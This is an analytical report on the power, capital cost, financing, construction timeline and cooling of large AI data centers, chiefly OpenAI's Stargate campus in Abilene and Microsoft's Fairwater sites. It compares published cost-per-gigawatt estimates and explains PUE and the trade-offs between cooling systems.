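The chip calculation is sound up to the 103 MW and then depends on an assumed PUE. At the 1.2 that Epoch AI uses for hyperscalers, the result would be 123 MW, below the whole range. A high value is more plausible here because Crusoe's closed-loop cooling, which evaporates no water, needs more electricity, and Texas summers are hot. The settled figure of 147 MW implies a peak PUE of 1.43. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the project's American sites, implies nearly the same ratio for the campus in Shackelford County, Texas, where the developer reported 1.4 GW of IT power and Epoch AI estimated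 2 GW in total.

Crusoe's 1.2 GW and the substations aren't really separate evidence, because the developers presumably ordered substations to match the capacity they planned. A substation can also have spare capacity. The gas plant gives the highest value in the table. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More Than Its Competitors'* cites a 360 MW permit for the plant, and dividing that by two assumes that Crusoe sized the plant for the first two buildings. Even if it did, a plant needs more capacity than its load so that it can keep supplying power while a turbine is out for repair.

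The cooling estimate comes from satellite images that show rows of air-cooled chillers around each building, with 24 fans per chiller. A chiller's capacity depends on how hard it runs. According to product specifications, the true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, although the errors have been much smaller in practice. Owners may also install spare chillers, which look the same from above as the ones in use.

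The best-supported estimate is 147 MW, near the bottom of the range, where the estimate from the chip count and Crusoe's own total agree to within a few percent. The high values seem to reflect how much power the site could supply or cool, which is more than it needs.

Crusoe's power figures can also mislead because a single announcement mixes IT power with facility power. It gives the IT power of the first two buildings, "200+ megawatts", but the facility power of all eight, 1.2 GW. Someone who treated both figures as the same measure would conclude that the first two buildings need about 100 MW each and the other six about 167 MW each, though all eight have the same design load.

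### From racks to dollars

The most useful published price is in an article that SemiAnalysis released in August 2025. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, put a GB200 NVL72 at $3.1 million for a typical hyperscaler. Networking between racks, storage and other items raise this to about $3.9 million. For one building at Abilene:

- 50,000 GPUs ÷ 72 = about 694 racks
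- 694 × $3.1 million = $2.2 billion for the racks alone
- 694 × $3.9 million = $2.7 billion with networking and storage

Eight buildings come to $21.7 billion. The article also prices an eight-chip H100 server, so the two generations can be set side by side:

| | H100 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Server or rack | $190,000 | $3.1 million |
| With networking, storage and other items | $250,000 | $3.9 million |
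| The same, per GPU | $31,000 | $54,000 |
| The same, per H100-equivalent | $31,000 | $21,000 |

A Blackwell GPU costs about 1.7 times as much as an H100 but has about 2.5 times the peak 8-bit performance, so the same amount of computing costs about a third less. At the price in the H100 column, the 200,000 chips in Colossus 1 would cost $6.3 billion, somewhat below the $7.1 billion in Epoch AI's dataset. Patel and Nishball note that H100 servers had become cheaper over the previous 18 months, and xAI bought many of its chips before then.

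The total for Abilene works out at $26.3 billion per gigawatt of IT power, close to Epoch AI's general rate of $26 billion for servers and networks. The agreement is reassuring, but the two estimates may not be independent, since Epoch AI takes one of its PUE figures from the same SemiAnalysis article and could have used the article's prices too.

Oracle's price is not public, and $3.9 million per rack may be too low for the later buildings, because Epoch AI thinks the site has a mix of B200 chips and newer, more expensive B300s. According to SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar*, a hyperscaler pays $2.31 an hour to own a chip in a GB300 rack, 24% more than the $1.86 for one in a GB200 rack. If every chip at Abilene were a B300 and the purchase price rose in the same proportion, the hardware would cost about $27 billion. Wing estimates about $5 million per NVL72 before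 networking, or $28 billion for the campus, but doesn't break that price down. Rack prices therefore support a range of roughly $22 billion to $28 billion, and the networking that Wing leaves out could raise the top by a few billion.

### The $40 billion report

In May 2025 several outlets reported a much larger sum. Techzine wrote that Oracle would spend $40 billion on about 400,000 GB200 superchips for Abilene, while SiliconANGLE (2025) described the order as 400,000 Nvidia chips.

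At first sight, the price suggests that the 400,000 units are superchips. At $40 billion in total, each unit costs $100,000. If a unit is a superchip with two GPUs, that is $50,000 per GPU, which is between the $43,000 a GPU costs in a bare rack and the $54,000 it costs with networking. If a unit is a single GPU, Oracle would be paying $7.2 million per rack, nearly twice the going rate.

But Abilene can't power 800,000 of these GPUs, and Oracle's delivery figures point to about 400,000. One of the two reported numbers must be wrong or must cover something else. Perhaps the $40 billion was the price of 400,000 superchips and Oracle meant to install half of them at other sites, or perhaps the chip count was right and somebody multiplied it by too high a price. Even at the early estimate in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 Superchip costs up to $70,000*, 400,000 superchips would cost at most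 $28 billion.

A third possibility is that the $40 billion was a budget for the whole project. The hardware ($21.7 billion) and buildings ($15 billion) add up to $36.7 billion, which is close. But Oracle doesn't pay for the buildings up front, and the outlets described a purchase of chips.

There is no direct evidence for any of these explanations. To estimate the cost of the hardware at Abilene, an estimator should multiply the number of racks by the price per rack. Averaging that result with the $40 billion would be a mistake, because the two figures probably measure different things.

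### Paying for the buildings

The money for the buildings is better documented but easy to count twice. Crusoe, the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and the investment platform Primary Digital Infrastructure formed a joint venture to fund construction, and reports about it contain at least six different sums:

| Sum | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| $3.4 billion | joint venture for the first two buildings, announced in October 2024 |
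| $2.3 billion | construction loan for those two buildings |
| $15 billion | joint venture for all eight buildings, announced in May 2025 |
| $7.1 billion | construction loan for the other six buildings |
| $9.6 billion | debt from JPMorgan |
| $5 billion | equity from Crusoe and Blue Owl |

The first two rows come from Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), a press release by the law firm that worked for Blue Owl. The third is from Crusoe (2025), and the last three are from Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

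Most of the rows in the table seem to be parts of others, so their $42 billion sum probably counts some money more than once. The two construction loans total $9.4 billion, close to the $9.6 billion of debt. That debt and the $5 billion of equity make $14.6 billion, close to the $15 billion for the joint venture. So $15 billion is the figure to use for all eight buildings. Lancium, which provides the land and the grid connection, separately raised $600 million, according to TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*.

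None of this spending is for chips. In notes on the site, Lockwood subtracts about $1.1 billion of infrastructure from the $3.4 billion for the first two buildings and infers that their contents cost $2.3 billion. That is far too little if the contents include the computers, since 100,000 GPUs cost $5.4 billion at the rack price above. The construction loan is also exactly $2.3 billion.

The joint venture's $15 billion for 824 MW of IT power works out to $18.2 billion per gigawatt. Cleanview reports that Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, gave Stanford students a figure of $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants. The campus would cost $15.8 billion if he meant IT power, only 5% more than the joint venture's figure, or $23 billion if he meant facility power, which is hard to reconcile with the financing.

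Either way, Abilene's buildings cost far more than the $9.9 billion implied by Epoch AI's general rate of $12 billion per gigawatt for a facility. The on-site power plant accounts for some of the difference. The financing and the rack price together give a capital cost of $36.7 billion for the campus, about 18% above Epoch AI's $31.2 billion.

SiliconANGLE reports that Oracle has leased the site for 15 years. The owners borrow to build and use the rent to repay their lenders, so adding Oracle's rent to the $15 billion would count the buildings twice, while counting only Oracle's spending on equipment would leave them out. The lease will probably outlast the chips, in which case the cost of computing at Abilene over 15 years would include at least one more set of racks.

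### From cleared land to a working campus

Epoch AI's record of the site shows how the capacity arrived:

| Date | Milestone | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| May 31, 2024 | workers start clearing land for buildings 1 and 2 | 0 |
| September 26, 2025 | building 1 operating | 103 MW |
| December 24, 2025 | building 2 operating | 206 MW |
| May 23, 2026 | buildings 3 and 4 operating (estimate) | 412 MW |
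| September 10, 2026 | buildings 5 and 6 delivered | 618 MW |
| November 1, 2026 | buildings 7 and 8 operating (estimate) | 824 MW |

The first building took 16 months from land clearing to operation, and the whole campus took about 29. Cleanview calls the construction of the first two buildings the fastest it has measured. Crusoe had about 2,000 people working on the site each day in March 2025, when it started on the other six buildings, and about 3,000 in May.

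Installing the racks took only a small part of this time. Oracle began delivering them in June 2025, and Epoch AI assumes three months were enough to fill building 1, or nearly eight racks a day. Oracle later became much faster, and in the summer of 2026 it delivered 131,000 GPUs, enough to fill about 1,800 racks, at a rate of about 20 racks a day.

Most of the dates in the table are inferences, because a building can look finished for months before its computers run. In the satellite image of March 24, 2026, buildings 3 and 4 looked complete, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. Epoch AI still counted four buildings as operating in mid-April, with 0.6 GW of facility power. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at Abilene. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI took this figure to be IT power, equivalent to about 300 MW for the facility, and went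 back to counting two buildings.

Their revised date of May 23 may still have been a little early. Oracle's 42% in June corresponds to 346 MW, not 412 MW, and Cleanview wrote the same month that buildings 3 and 4 weren't online yet. Buildings may also go offline after they open. Cleanview cites reporting by The Information that problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter.

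Forecasts for the site were slightly too optimistic. Crusoe had planned to energize all eight buildings by mid-2026, and its building permits gave March 2026 for buildings 3 and 4. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted that the campus would pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026. The campus needed seven buildings at 147 MW each to pass 1 GW, which it did about four months late according to Epoch AI's own record.

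The November date for the last two buildings is a projection. In March 2026, building 8 looked roughly as building 3 had looked the previous September. Epoch AI was then expecting building 3 to open about seven months after that September, so it added seven months to March for the last two buildings. Oracle gave no date for these buildings in September, but in June it had expected to deliver the remaining capacity in the quarter ending in November, according to Converge Digest.

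New images of Abilene will show more construction, but not all of it is for Stargate. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the campus to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took over the 900 MW site next door. An estimate of OpenAI's chips at Abilene that starts from 2.1 GW should first subtract Microsoft's share.

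## A one-gigawatt budget: building, power distribution, backup and cooling

The buildings at Abilene cost about $18.2 billion per gigawatt of IT power, about 50% more than Epoch AI's general rate of $12 billion. That rate comes from a cost model of a hypothetical site, with prices from surveys and price lists. The site is a data center with 1 GW of IT power, owned and run by an American hyperscaler. It contains only GB200 NVL72 racks and gets all its electricity from the grid. It would cost $38 billion, made up of $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction, land and utility works.

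For a 1 GW site, the total cost in billions of dollars equals the cost per megawatt in millions, so $38 billion is $38 million per megawatt.

### Servers and networks

At about 2.09 kW of IT power per GPU, 1 GW is enough for roughly 480,000 GPUs, which fill 6,667 racks. Using the prices that Patel and Nishball published:

- 6,667 racks × $3.1 million = $20.7 billion for the racks alone
- 6,667 racks × $3.9 million = $26.0 billion with networking, storage and other items

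The second result equals Epoch AI's figure because both use server and network prices published by SemiAnalysis. The close match at Abilene between rack prices and the $26 billion rate therefore does not independently confirm either one.

### The building

Epoch AI starts its estimate of the facility's cost with an index by the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend, which collected costs from more than 300 projects in over 20 countries. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* puts an air-cooled data center at $9.50 per watt of IT power in Charlotte, $9.80 in Phoenix and Columbus, and $9.90 in Atlanta, but $12.90 in New Jersey and $13.30 in Silicon Valley. The figures are for a building of 30 to 50 MW.

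A site full of GB200 racks needs liquid cooling. Turner & Townsend found that liquid-cooled data centers in the United States cost 7–10% more than air-cooled ones of similar IT capacity. If the air-cooled version costs $10 million per megawatt, the middle of that range gives about $10.9 million. Turner & Townsend's typical cost shares for the two designs show where the extra money goes:

| Cost per MW of IT power | Air-cooled | Liquid-cooled |
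|---|---|---|
| Electrical systems | $5.4 million | $5.2 million |
| Mechanical systems, chiefly cooling | $2.2 million | $3.6 million |
| Shell and architectural work | $1.4 million | $1.0 million |
| Contractor's site costs and fees | $1.0 million | $1.1 million |
| Total | $10.0 million | $10.9 million |

Mechanical systems cost over 60% more in the liquid-cooled design, but savings elsewhere offset much of that. Denser racks need a smaller building, and some AI sites can run with less backup equipment than a cloud data center. The 10% premium for liquid cooling applies to the cost of the whole building, so adding 10% to the cooling line alone would greatly understate it.

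Turner & Townsend's index excludes land, utility works, site works, professional fees and IT equipment. Epoch AI adds some of these costs. It estimates the acreage from 18 large data centers that have reported both acres and megawatts, and prices it at the October 2024 average for data center land. It takes substation sizes from Dominion Energy, the main utility in Virginia, and unit costs from MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest. It also adds fiber-optic cable to connect the site to other data centers.

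With the building at $10.9 million per megawatt, Epoch AI's total leaves about $1.1 million for these additions. The full budget is then roughly:

| Item | Cost per MW of IT power | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| GPU racks | $20.7 million | 54% |
| Networking, storage and other items | $5.3 million | 14% |
| Electrical systems | $5.2 million | 14% |
| Mechanical systems, chiefly cooling | $3.6 million | 9% |
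| Contractor's site costs and fees | $1.1 million | 3% |
| Shell and architectural work | $1.0 million | 3% |
| Land, substations and external cable | $1.1 million | 3% |
| Total | $38.0 million | 100% |

The facility lines are approximate because Epoch AI uses a weighted average of American markets, not a round $10 million. Location can make a bigger difference, since moving the site from Charlotte to Silicon Valley would add about $4 billion per gigawatt, or 11% of the total, even if the land cost the same.

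Other surveys mostly give higher figures. In its *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook*, the property services firm JLL forecasts a global average of $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, up from $10.7 million in 2025. This figure also covers an air-cooled building without land. JLL adds 10% for liquid cooling, which brings the total to $12.4 million. In its *Midyear Outlook*, the property firm CBRE puts the most demanding high-density buildings at $14 million to $16 million per megawatt.

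Cushman & Wakefield's 2026 cost guide gives the widest range. A data center on undeveloped land in the United States and Canada costs between $8.9 million and $23.3 million per megawatt, without the chips, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. This range includes land, at 7% of the cost, and contingencies, at 16%. Contingencies are money that a developer sets aside for surprises and may not spend, so a budget that includes them can be well above the final bill.

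Cushman & Wakefield also found that costs had risen by an average of 21% since its previous guide in late 2024. IREI's *Data center construction costs rise 21% per-MW* (2026) attributes the rise to supply shortages, wages, land and the price of critical components. Turner & Townsend's index rose only 5.5% in 2025, but it covers conventional air-cooled buildings and excludes land. Epoch AI's $12 million figure relies on that index and on a 2024 land price, so it is probably too low for a site ordered today. A 21% increase in the facility cost would add $2.5 billion, less than 7% of the whole budget.

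### Transformers, batteries and generators

Turner & Townsend groups many kinds of equipment under electrical systems. The brokerage firm Bernstein published a finer breakdown in November 2025, which Investing.com summarized in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein puts the total at $35 billion per gigawatt, or $5.9 million per GB200 rack, of which $3.4 million is for computing hardware and $2.5 million is for the physical infrastructure around it.

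To compare this with Epoch AI's budget, an estimator has to know which power Bernstein's gigawatt refers to. The total is enough for 5,932 racks. In an update from October 2026, which a Chinese news service summarized in 财联社's *海外研选* (2026), Bernstein assumes that the AI racks draw 78% of the site's total load. If that was also true in 2025, each rack gets 132 kW, a normal load for a GB200 rack. Bernstein's gigawatt is therefore facility power. At its PUE of 1.15, the site has 870 MW of IT power, and multiplying the costs by 1.15 puts them on Epoch AI's base:

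| Item | Share of Bernstein's total | Cost per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 39% | $15.7 million |
| Networking | 13% | $5.2 million |
| CPUs, storage and other computing hardware | 6% | $2.4 million |
| Generators and turbines | 6% | $2.4 million |
| Transformers | 5% | $2.0 million |
| UPS | 4% | $1.6 million |
| Cooling | 4% | $1.6 million |
| Other mechanical and electrical work | about 14% | $5.6 million |
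| Land, building and everything else | about 9% | $3.6 million |

The last two rows are remainders. Bernstein puts mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third of the total, and the four kinds of equipment listed above those rows account for only 19%. The other 14% presumably includes switchgear, the cabinets of switches and circuit breakers that distribute current around the site and cut it off when something fails. It probably also includes busways, pipework and the labor of installing everything. Labor has no row in Turner & Townsend's figures either, which include wages in the cost of each type of work.

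Cooling estimates depend heavily on what each source counts. Bernstein's $1.6 million per megawatt is less than half of the $3.6 million for mechanical systems in Turner & Townsend's split. Bernstein may be counting only the equipment, while Turner & Townsend include installation. Bernstein's October update, which covers newer systems, puts cooling at $2.1 million on the same base. Its total for the facility fell to $14.6 million per megawatt from $17 million a year earlier, even though Cushman & Wakefield found that construction costs rose.

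Backup is the easiest part of this budget for an owner to reduce. The UPS and generator lines come to $4 billion per gigawatt, about a tenth of Bernstein's total, and a training site that can tolerate interruptions may not need all of that equipment. But the generator line also includes turbines, which are the main source of power at some sites, so an estimator can't count all $2.4 million as backup.

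According to CRE Daily, switchgear cost 60% more in early 2026 than in December 2021, generators and motors 33% more, cooling equipment 32% more and transformers 29% more. Buyers wait 60 to 100 weeks for a generator and 68 to 113 weeks for a transformer mounted on a concrete pad outside a building.

Waiting for generators and turbines can cost more than the equipment itself. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimated that opening a 100 MW data center in the United States a year late would reduce its lifetime value by about $550 million. At Bernstein's rate, all the generators and turbines for a site of that size cost about $240 million. The owner could pay triple that and still gain if the equipment arrived a year sooner. Survey averages may therefore understate what a developer in a hurry pays.

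### Why published totals differ

Most of the disagreement between published costs per gigawatt comes from the choice between IT power and facility power. On a common base, the estimates for Blackwell hardware look like this:

| Estimate | Published cost | Power it refers to | Cost per GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $38 billion per GW | IT | $38 billion |
| Bernstein, November 2025 | $35 billion per GW | facility, PUE 1.15 | $40 billion |
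| Bernstein, October 2026 | $36.5 billion per GW | facility, PUE 1.15 | $42 billion |
| Abilene, from rack prices and financing | $36.7 billion for 824 MW | IT | $45 billion |

Bernstein's estimate is about 6% higher than Epoch AI's per gigawatt of IT power, although its total is lower, at $35 billion against $38 billion. Bernstein's site holds 427,000 GPUs, or 491,000 per gigawatt of IT power, about 2% more than Epoch AI's 480,000.

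Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), an economist at Columbia Business School, gives a higher estimate in *Financing the AI Buildout*. He puts a campus with 200 MW of facility power at $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. With his PUE of 1.2, that is $49 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The $8.2 billion includes $2.2 billion for the facility, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for IT equipment.

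Van Nieuwerburgh assumes newer hardware, GB300 racks at 142 kW each. He also assigns all of the IT power to racks, leaving none for the network and storage outside them, which raises the rack count. The facility cost may also be too high because his March draft multiplied a construction cost of $11 million per megawatt by 200 MW, giving $2.2 billion. Construction surveys such as Turner & Townsend's count only IT power, and 167 MW of IT power at that rate costs $1.8 billion.

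The $5.6 billion for IT equipment is also less certain than it looks. In March he derived it by assuming that 70% of the capacity ran GPUs at $40 million per megawatt. In the September version he counts racks and gets the same total. The two methods could agree by chance, but an estimator shouldn't count the two drafts as separate evidence.

Some totals don't specify whether a gigawatt means facility power or IT power. Bloomberg Intelligence used Cushman & Wakefield's data to estimate that a 1 GW data center in Abilene would cost over $30 billion, according to IT之家's *彭博行业研究分析AI数据中心成本* (2026). It may well mean facility power, since the $36.7 billion estimate for Stargate Abilene, which has 1.18 GW of facility power, works out to $31 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI likewise gives a typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, which implies an average peak PUE of about 1.27.

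Some of the remaining differences arise because only some of the figures include power plants. Epoch AI's model includes none, Bernstein's includes some turbines, and the financing at Abilene appears to cover a gas plant. Van Nieuwerburgh's $0.4 billion covers substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection.

A budget includes supplier margins, so the price of hardware can be several times what it costs to make. Bernstein estimates that Nvidia keeps about 70% of its revenue as gross profit, and that this profit makes up around 29% of spending on AI data centers. That is about $10 billion of the $35 billion. If the chip supplier took a 50% margin instead, the same money would buy nearly 19% more racks. A large discount from Nvidia would therefore reduce the total far more than a discount on chillers.

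Broadcom and AMD have cited $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, but this is their potential revenue, not the cost of the site. Nvidia has given a total of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, which Bernstein thinks is based on later, more expensive generations of chips.

For a Blackwell site that buys all its power from the grid, $38 billion to $42 billion per gigawatt of IT power is a reasonable range. Epoch AI's rate is at the low end, and the cost of a site that builds its own power plant could easily be above that range.

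### Applying the rate to a real site

Epoch AI calculates the capital cost it publishes for each data center, including Abilene, by multiplying its estimate of the site's IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt. The figures are therefore not independent evidence of what the sites cost, and dividing any of them by the site's IT power returns $38 billion per gigawatt.

An error in the power estimate also throws off the cost estimate by the same factor. For a site estimated at 1 GW, Epoch AI's margin of a factor of 1.4 gives a cost range of $27 billion to $53 billion, not counting uncertainty about the price of the hardware or the building.

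The rate is still useful for comparing a site with a typical one. If an owner's filings or loan documents imply a very different cost per gigawatt, the power estimate may be wrong, the documents may cover only part of the site, or the owner may have paid an unusual price. Timing can also explain a difference, because Epoch AI counts the capital a site needs by the time it opens, and an owner who borrowed the money may not finish paying for years.

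### From capital cost to annual cost

A GPU wears out or becomes obsolete much sooner than a building, so adding their prices together understates how much the hardware matters over time. Economists handle this with a capital recovery factor (CRF), the fraction of an asset's price that the owner must recover each year to repay the investment with a return over the asset's life. It works like the fixed payment on a mortgage:

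CRF = r × (1 + r)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

Here r is the annual return that investors and lenders require, and n is the life in years. Epoch AI uses a CRF of 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for facilities. A return of about 9% would fit both factors if servers and networks last around five and a half years and facilities last around 14 years.

Electricity is the largest running cost that can be worked out from published inputs. Epoch AI assumes that the IT equipment draws 71% of its capacity on average, and it uses an annual PUE of 1.14 instead of a peak one:

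- 1,000 MW × 0.71 × 1.14 = 809 MW on average
- 809 MW × 8,760 hours = 7.09 million megawatt-hours a year
- 7.09 million MWh × $83.40 = $0.59 billion

The price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour is an average of industrial rates across the states, weighted by the number of data center projects in each. The annual cost is then:

| Item | Calculation | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networks | $26 billion × 0.24 | $6.24 billion |
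| Facility | $12 billion × 0.13 | $1.56 billion |
| Electricity | 7.09 million MWh × $83.40 | $0.59 billion |
| Total | | $8.39 billion |

Epoch AI's own total is $8.5 billion a year. Rounding can explain why the difference of $0.11 billion looks too small to pay for maintenance, staff, taxes and water. If the hardware's CRF were really 0.235, which rounds to 0.24, another $0.13 billion would be available for them. Epoch AI also treats land separately, counting only the return on the money tied up in it, because land doesn't wear out.

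An earlier version of the model gave a cost of $10.8 million per megawatt per year, compared with $8.5 million now. It covered a 100 MW site with air-cooled H100 servers, and Epoch AI has since changed the size, the hardware and some of the prices.

Electricity makes up only 7% of the annual cost. Bernstein estimates the same bill at $1.3 billion, more than twice as high, because it assumes a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a site that draws its full gigawatt all year. Even that would be well under a quarter of the annual hardware cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a similar estimate from New Street Research, an investment research firm, that annual depreciation of IT equipment is about seven times the cost of electricity.

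### How long the hardware lasts

The life of the hardware affects the annual cost more than any other assumption about running the site. Epoch AI gives about $13 billion a year for a three-year life and $7 billion for a seven-year life. With a 9% return, and with all other costs unchanged, the steps between them are approximately:

| Hardware life | CRF | Annual cost | Cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
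| 3 years | 0.395 | $12.5 billion | $2.98 |
| 4 years | 0.309 | $10.3 billion | $2.45 |
| 5 years | 0.257 | $8.9 billion | $2.13 |
| 6 years | 0.223 | $8.1 billion | $1.92 |
| 7 years | 0.199 | $7.4 billion | $1.77 |

The last column divides the annual cost by 480,000 GPUs and 8,760 hours, including idle hours. Epoch AI's $8.5 billion is $2.02 per GPU-hour. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning a GPU in a GB200 rack at $1.86 per hour, and Bernstein's October estimate is $1.77, so the three are within about 14% of one another. Bernstein's estimate is the more useful comparison because Epoch AI got its hardware prices from SemiAnalysis.

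Companies assume different equipment lifetimes in their accounts. 财联社 reports that Google and the cloud company CoreWeave spread the cost over six years, Amazon over five, Meta over four to five and Microsoft over two to six. Using Amazon's five years instead of Google's six raises the annual cost of the same site by about $0.9 billion, which is more than its annual electricity bill.

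## Microsoft's Fairwater sites: liquid cooling and how much backup to buy

AI chips have changed cooling and backup power more than any other part of a facility. Microsoft has described its choices on both for Fairwater, its standard design for AI data centers. The first two Fairwater sites are in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and Fayetteville, Georgia, near Atlanta.

### Two sites with one design

The Wisconsin site covers 315 acres and has three buildings with 1.2 million square feet under their roofs, according to Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025). Lockwood describes them as a two-story hall for GPUs, a long single-story building for storage and ordinary processors, and a cooling plant. The second story lets Microsoft connect racks to others directly above or below them, which shortens the cables.

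Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* give these estimates:

| | Wisconsin | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing began | July 2023 | April 2023 |
| First computers in operation | April 2026 | October 2025 |
| IT power | 369 MW | 636 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 446,000 | 769,000 |

At 2.09 kW of IT power per GPU, that is about 177,000 GPUs in Wisconsin and 304,000 in Atlanta.

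Press reports offer a rough check on the Wisconsin figure. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says* gives a capacity of 337.6 MW, while Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the first phase would use 450 MW. If the 450 MW is facility power, Epoch AI's 369 MW implies a peak PUE of 1.22 and CRN's figure implies 1.33, both of which are plausible. But Epoch AI relied partly on company disclosures and regulatory filings for this site, so it may have used the 450 MW figure to derive its estimate.

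Epoch AI projects that the Wisconsin site will reach 2,263 MW in May 2028, when it expects nine more buildings to open northwest of the first two. That looks early, because the timeline Microsoft (2026) showed residents in June has four buildings in that area complete in late 2028, with further phases until 2030.

### Why air can't cool these racks

Each rack in Atlanta draws about 140 kW, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), and nearly all of it becomes heat. The flow of air or water that can carry the heat away is:

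flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity per cubic meter × temperature rise)

It takes about 1,200 joules to warm a cubic meter of air by 1°C and about 4.18 million joules to do the same for water. If either one warms by 15°C on its way through the rack, the flows are:

- Air: 140,000 W ÷ (1,200 × 15) = 7.8 cubic meters per second
- Water: 140,000 W ÷ (4,180,000 × 15) = 0.0022 cubic meters, or 2.2 liters, per second

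The front of a rack measures about 1.3 square meters, so the air would have to move at 6 meters per second even if nothing blocked the opening. Servers block most of it, so the real speed would be much higher.

An ordinary 10 kW rack needs one fourteenth as much air. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of the airflow, so pushing 14 times as much air through the same rack takes about 2,700 times the power. Fans that use 200 W in the 10 kW rack would need about 550 kW at the higher airflow, nearly four times as much as the computers they cool. Engineers could spread the servers out and use larger fans, but then the chips would be too far apart for the short copper cables that connect them.

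The water, by contrast, can flow through a pipe 4 cm wide at less than 2 meters per second. The rack still needs some air cooling because small components often have no cold plate. If they gave off 15% of the heat, the air would have to remove 21 kW, twice the heat from a whole ordinary rack.

### From the cold plate to the outdoors

The coolant typically flows from the cold plates to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), a cabinet with pumps, filters and a heat exchanger. Thin metal plates in the heat exchanger separate the coolant from the building's water, so heat can cross but the liquids don't mix. This keeps dirt in the building's water out of the cold plates' narrow channels. It also limits a leak in a server to the coolant in one small loop.

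The building's water then carries the heat outside. Microsoft uses liquid cooling for over 90% of the Wisconsin site's capacity. If the water warms by 15°C, removing 90% of 369 MW of heat takes 5.3 cubic meters of water per second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in eight minutes. The hot water goes to cooling "fins" on each side of the data center, where 172 fans, each 20 feet across, help cool it.

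Lockwood calls the fins dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans. Microsoft says the site has the second-largest water-cooled chiller plant in the world. Both descriptions can be true if the chillers are inside the cooling building and pass their heat to water that circulates through the fins. A conventional plant would send that water to evaporative cooling towers.

The other 10% or so of the capacity is traditional servers cooled by outdoor air. When the temperature rises above 85°F, water flows into their cooling system and circulates two to five times, according to Microsoft (2025). Some of it evaporates, and most of the rest goes to the local wastewater plant. Microsoft expects to need water for these servers less than 5% of the year, or under 438 hours.

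### Dry coolers, chillers and towers

A dry cooler needs electricity only for fans and pumps, but it can't make water colder than the outdoor air, so on a hot day the water may be too warm for the equipment. A chiller can cool water below the outdoor temperature, but its compressor uses far more power. At full load, an air-cooled chiller typically moves about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. A water-cooled chiller with a tower typically moves about six, because evaporation cools the water that carries away its heat.

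For 1 GW of heat on a hot day, the approximate requirements are:

| Equipment | Electricity | Water evaporated | Outdoor space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry coolers alone | 30 MW | none | large |
| Air-cooled chillers | 330 MW | none | large |
| Water-cooled chillers with towers | 170 MW, plus fans and pumps | 11 million gallons a day | small |

Fairwater appears to combine water-cooled chillers with dry coolers, a setup that would evaporate no water. On a hot day it would probably use more power than a plant with cooling towers, because the chillers would have to pass their heat to warmer water. On a cool day the dry coolers may be able to remove most of the heat, letting the chillers' compressors slow down or stop.

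Cooling towers save a lot of space. Each tower fan at Google's Omaha building provides about 15 MW of cooling capacity. Fairwater's fans are slightly larger, but each serves only about 2 MW of computing equipment, which is why Epoch AI's formula for towers gave an impossible result there.

The water saving is just as large. Microsoft compares the initial fill of the Atlanta cooling system to what 20 homes use in a year, and it designed the system to run on that water for at least six years. At 300 gallons per home per day, the fill is about 2.2 million gallons. Two Atlanta buildings, with 321 MW of IT power, were operating when Microsoft published the comparison. If they ran at 70% of capacity and used cooling towers instead, they would evaporate about 2.5 million gallons a day.

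QTS's *Data Center Campus*, a page by the developer that built the Atlanta site, also says that the campus uses no water for cooling once it is operating. In Wisconsin, where some servers are cooled by evaporation, Microsoft cites a news report that puts the data centers' total water use at up to 8.4 million gallons a year. If the first Fairwater building used cooling towers, they alone would evaporate that much in about three days.

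### How cooling drives PUE

Cooling is usually the largest part of the difference between IT power and facility power, so the choice of cooling equipment largely determines the PUE. If electrical losses, lighting and pumps add 7% to IT power, the hot-day figures above give a peak PUE of about 1.10 for dry coolers alone, 1.24 for chillers with towers and 1.40 for air-cooled chillers. The 7% is a rough assumption, but the results show why Epoch AI raises its peak PUE for sites with air cooling.

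The average over a year can be much lower than the peak. If a site with air-cooled chillers ran at a PUE of 1.40 for a quarter of the year and could switch off its compressors and run at 1.10 the rest of the time, it would average about 1.18. Published values therefore differ partly because some are averages and others are peaks:

| PUE | What it describes | Overhead for 1 GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
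| 1.09 | Google's data centers, 2025 average | 90 MW |
| 1.14 | Lawrence Berkeley's estimate for AI sites, 2023 average | 140 MW |
| 1.2 | Epoch AI's default for hyperscalers, peak | 200 MW |
| 1.3 | Epoch AI's 96 tracked sites combined, peak | 300 MW |
| 1.4 | Epoch AI's default for other owners, peak | 400 MW |
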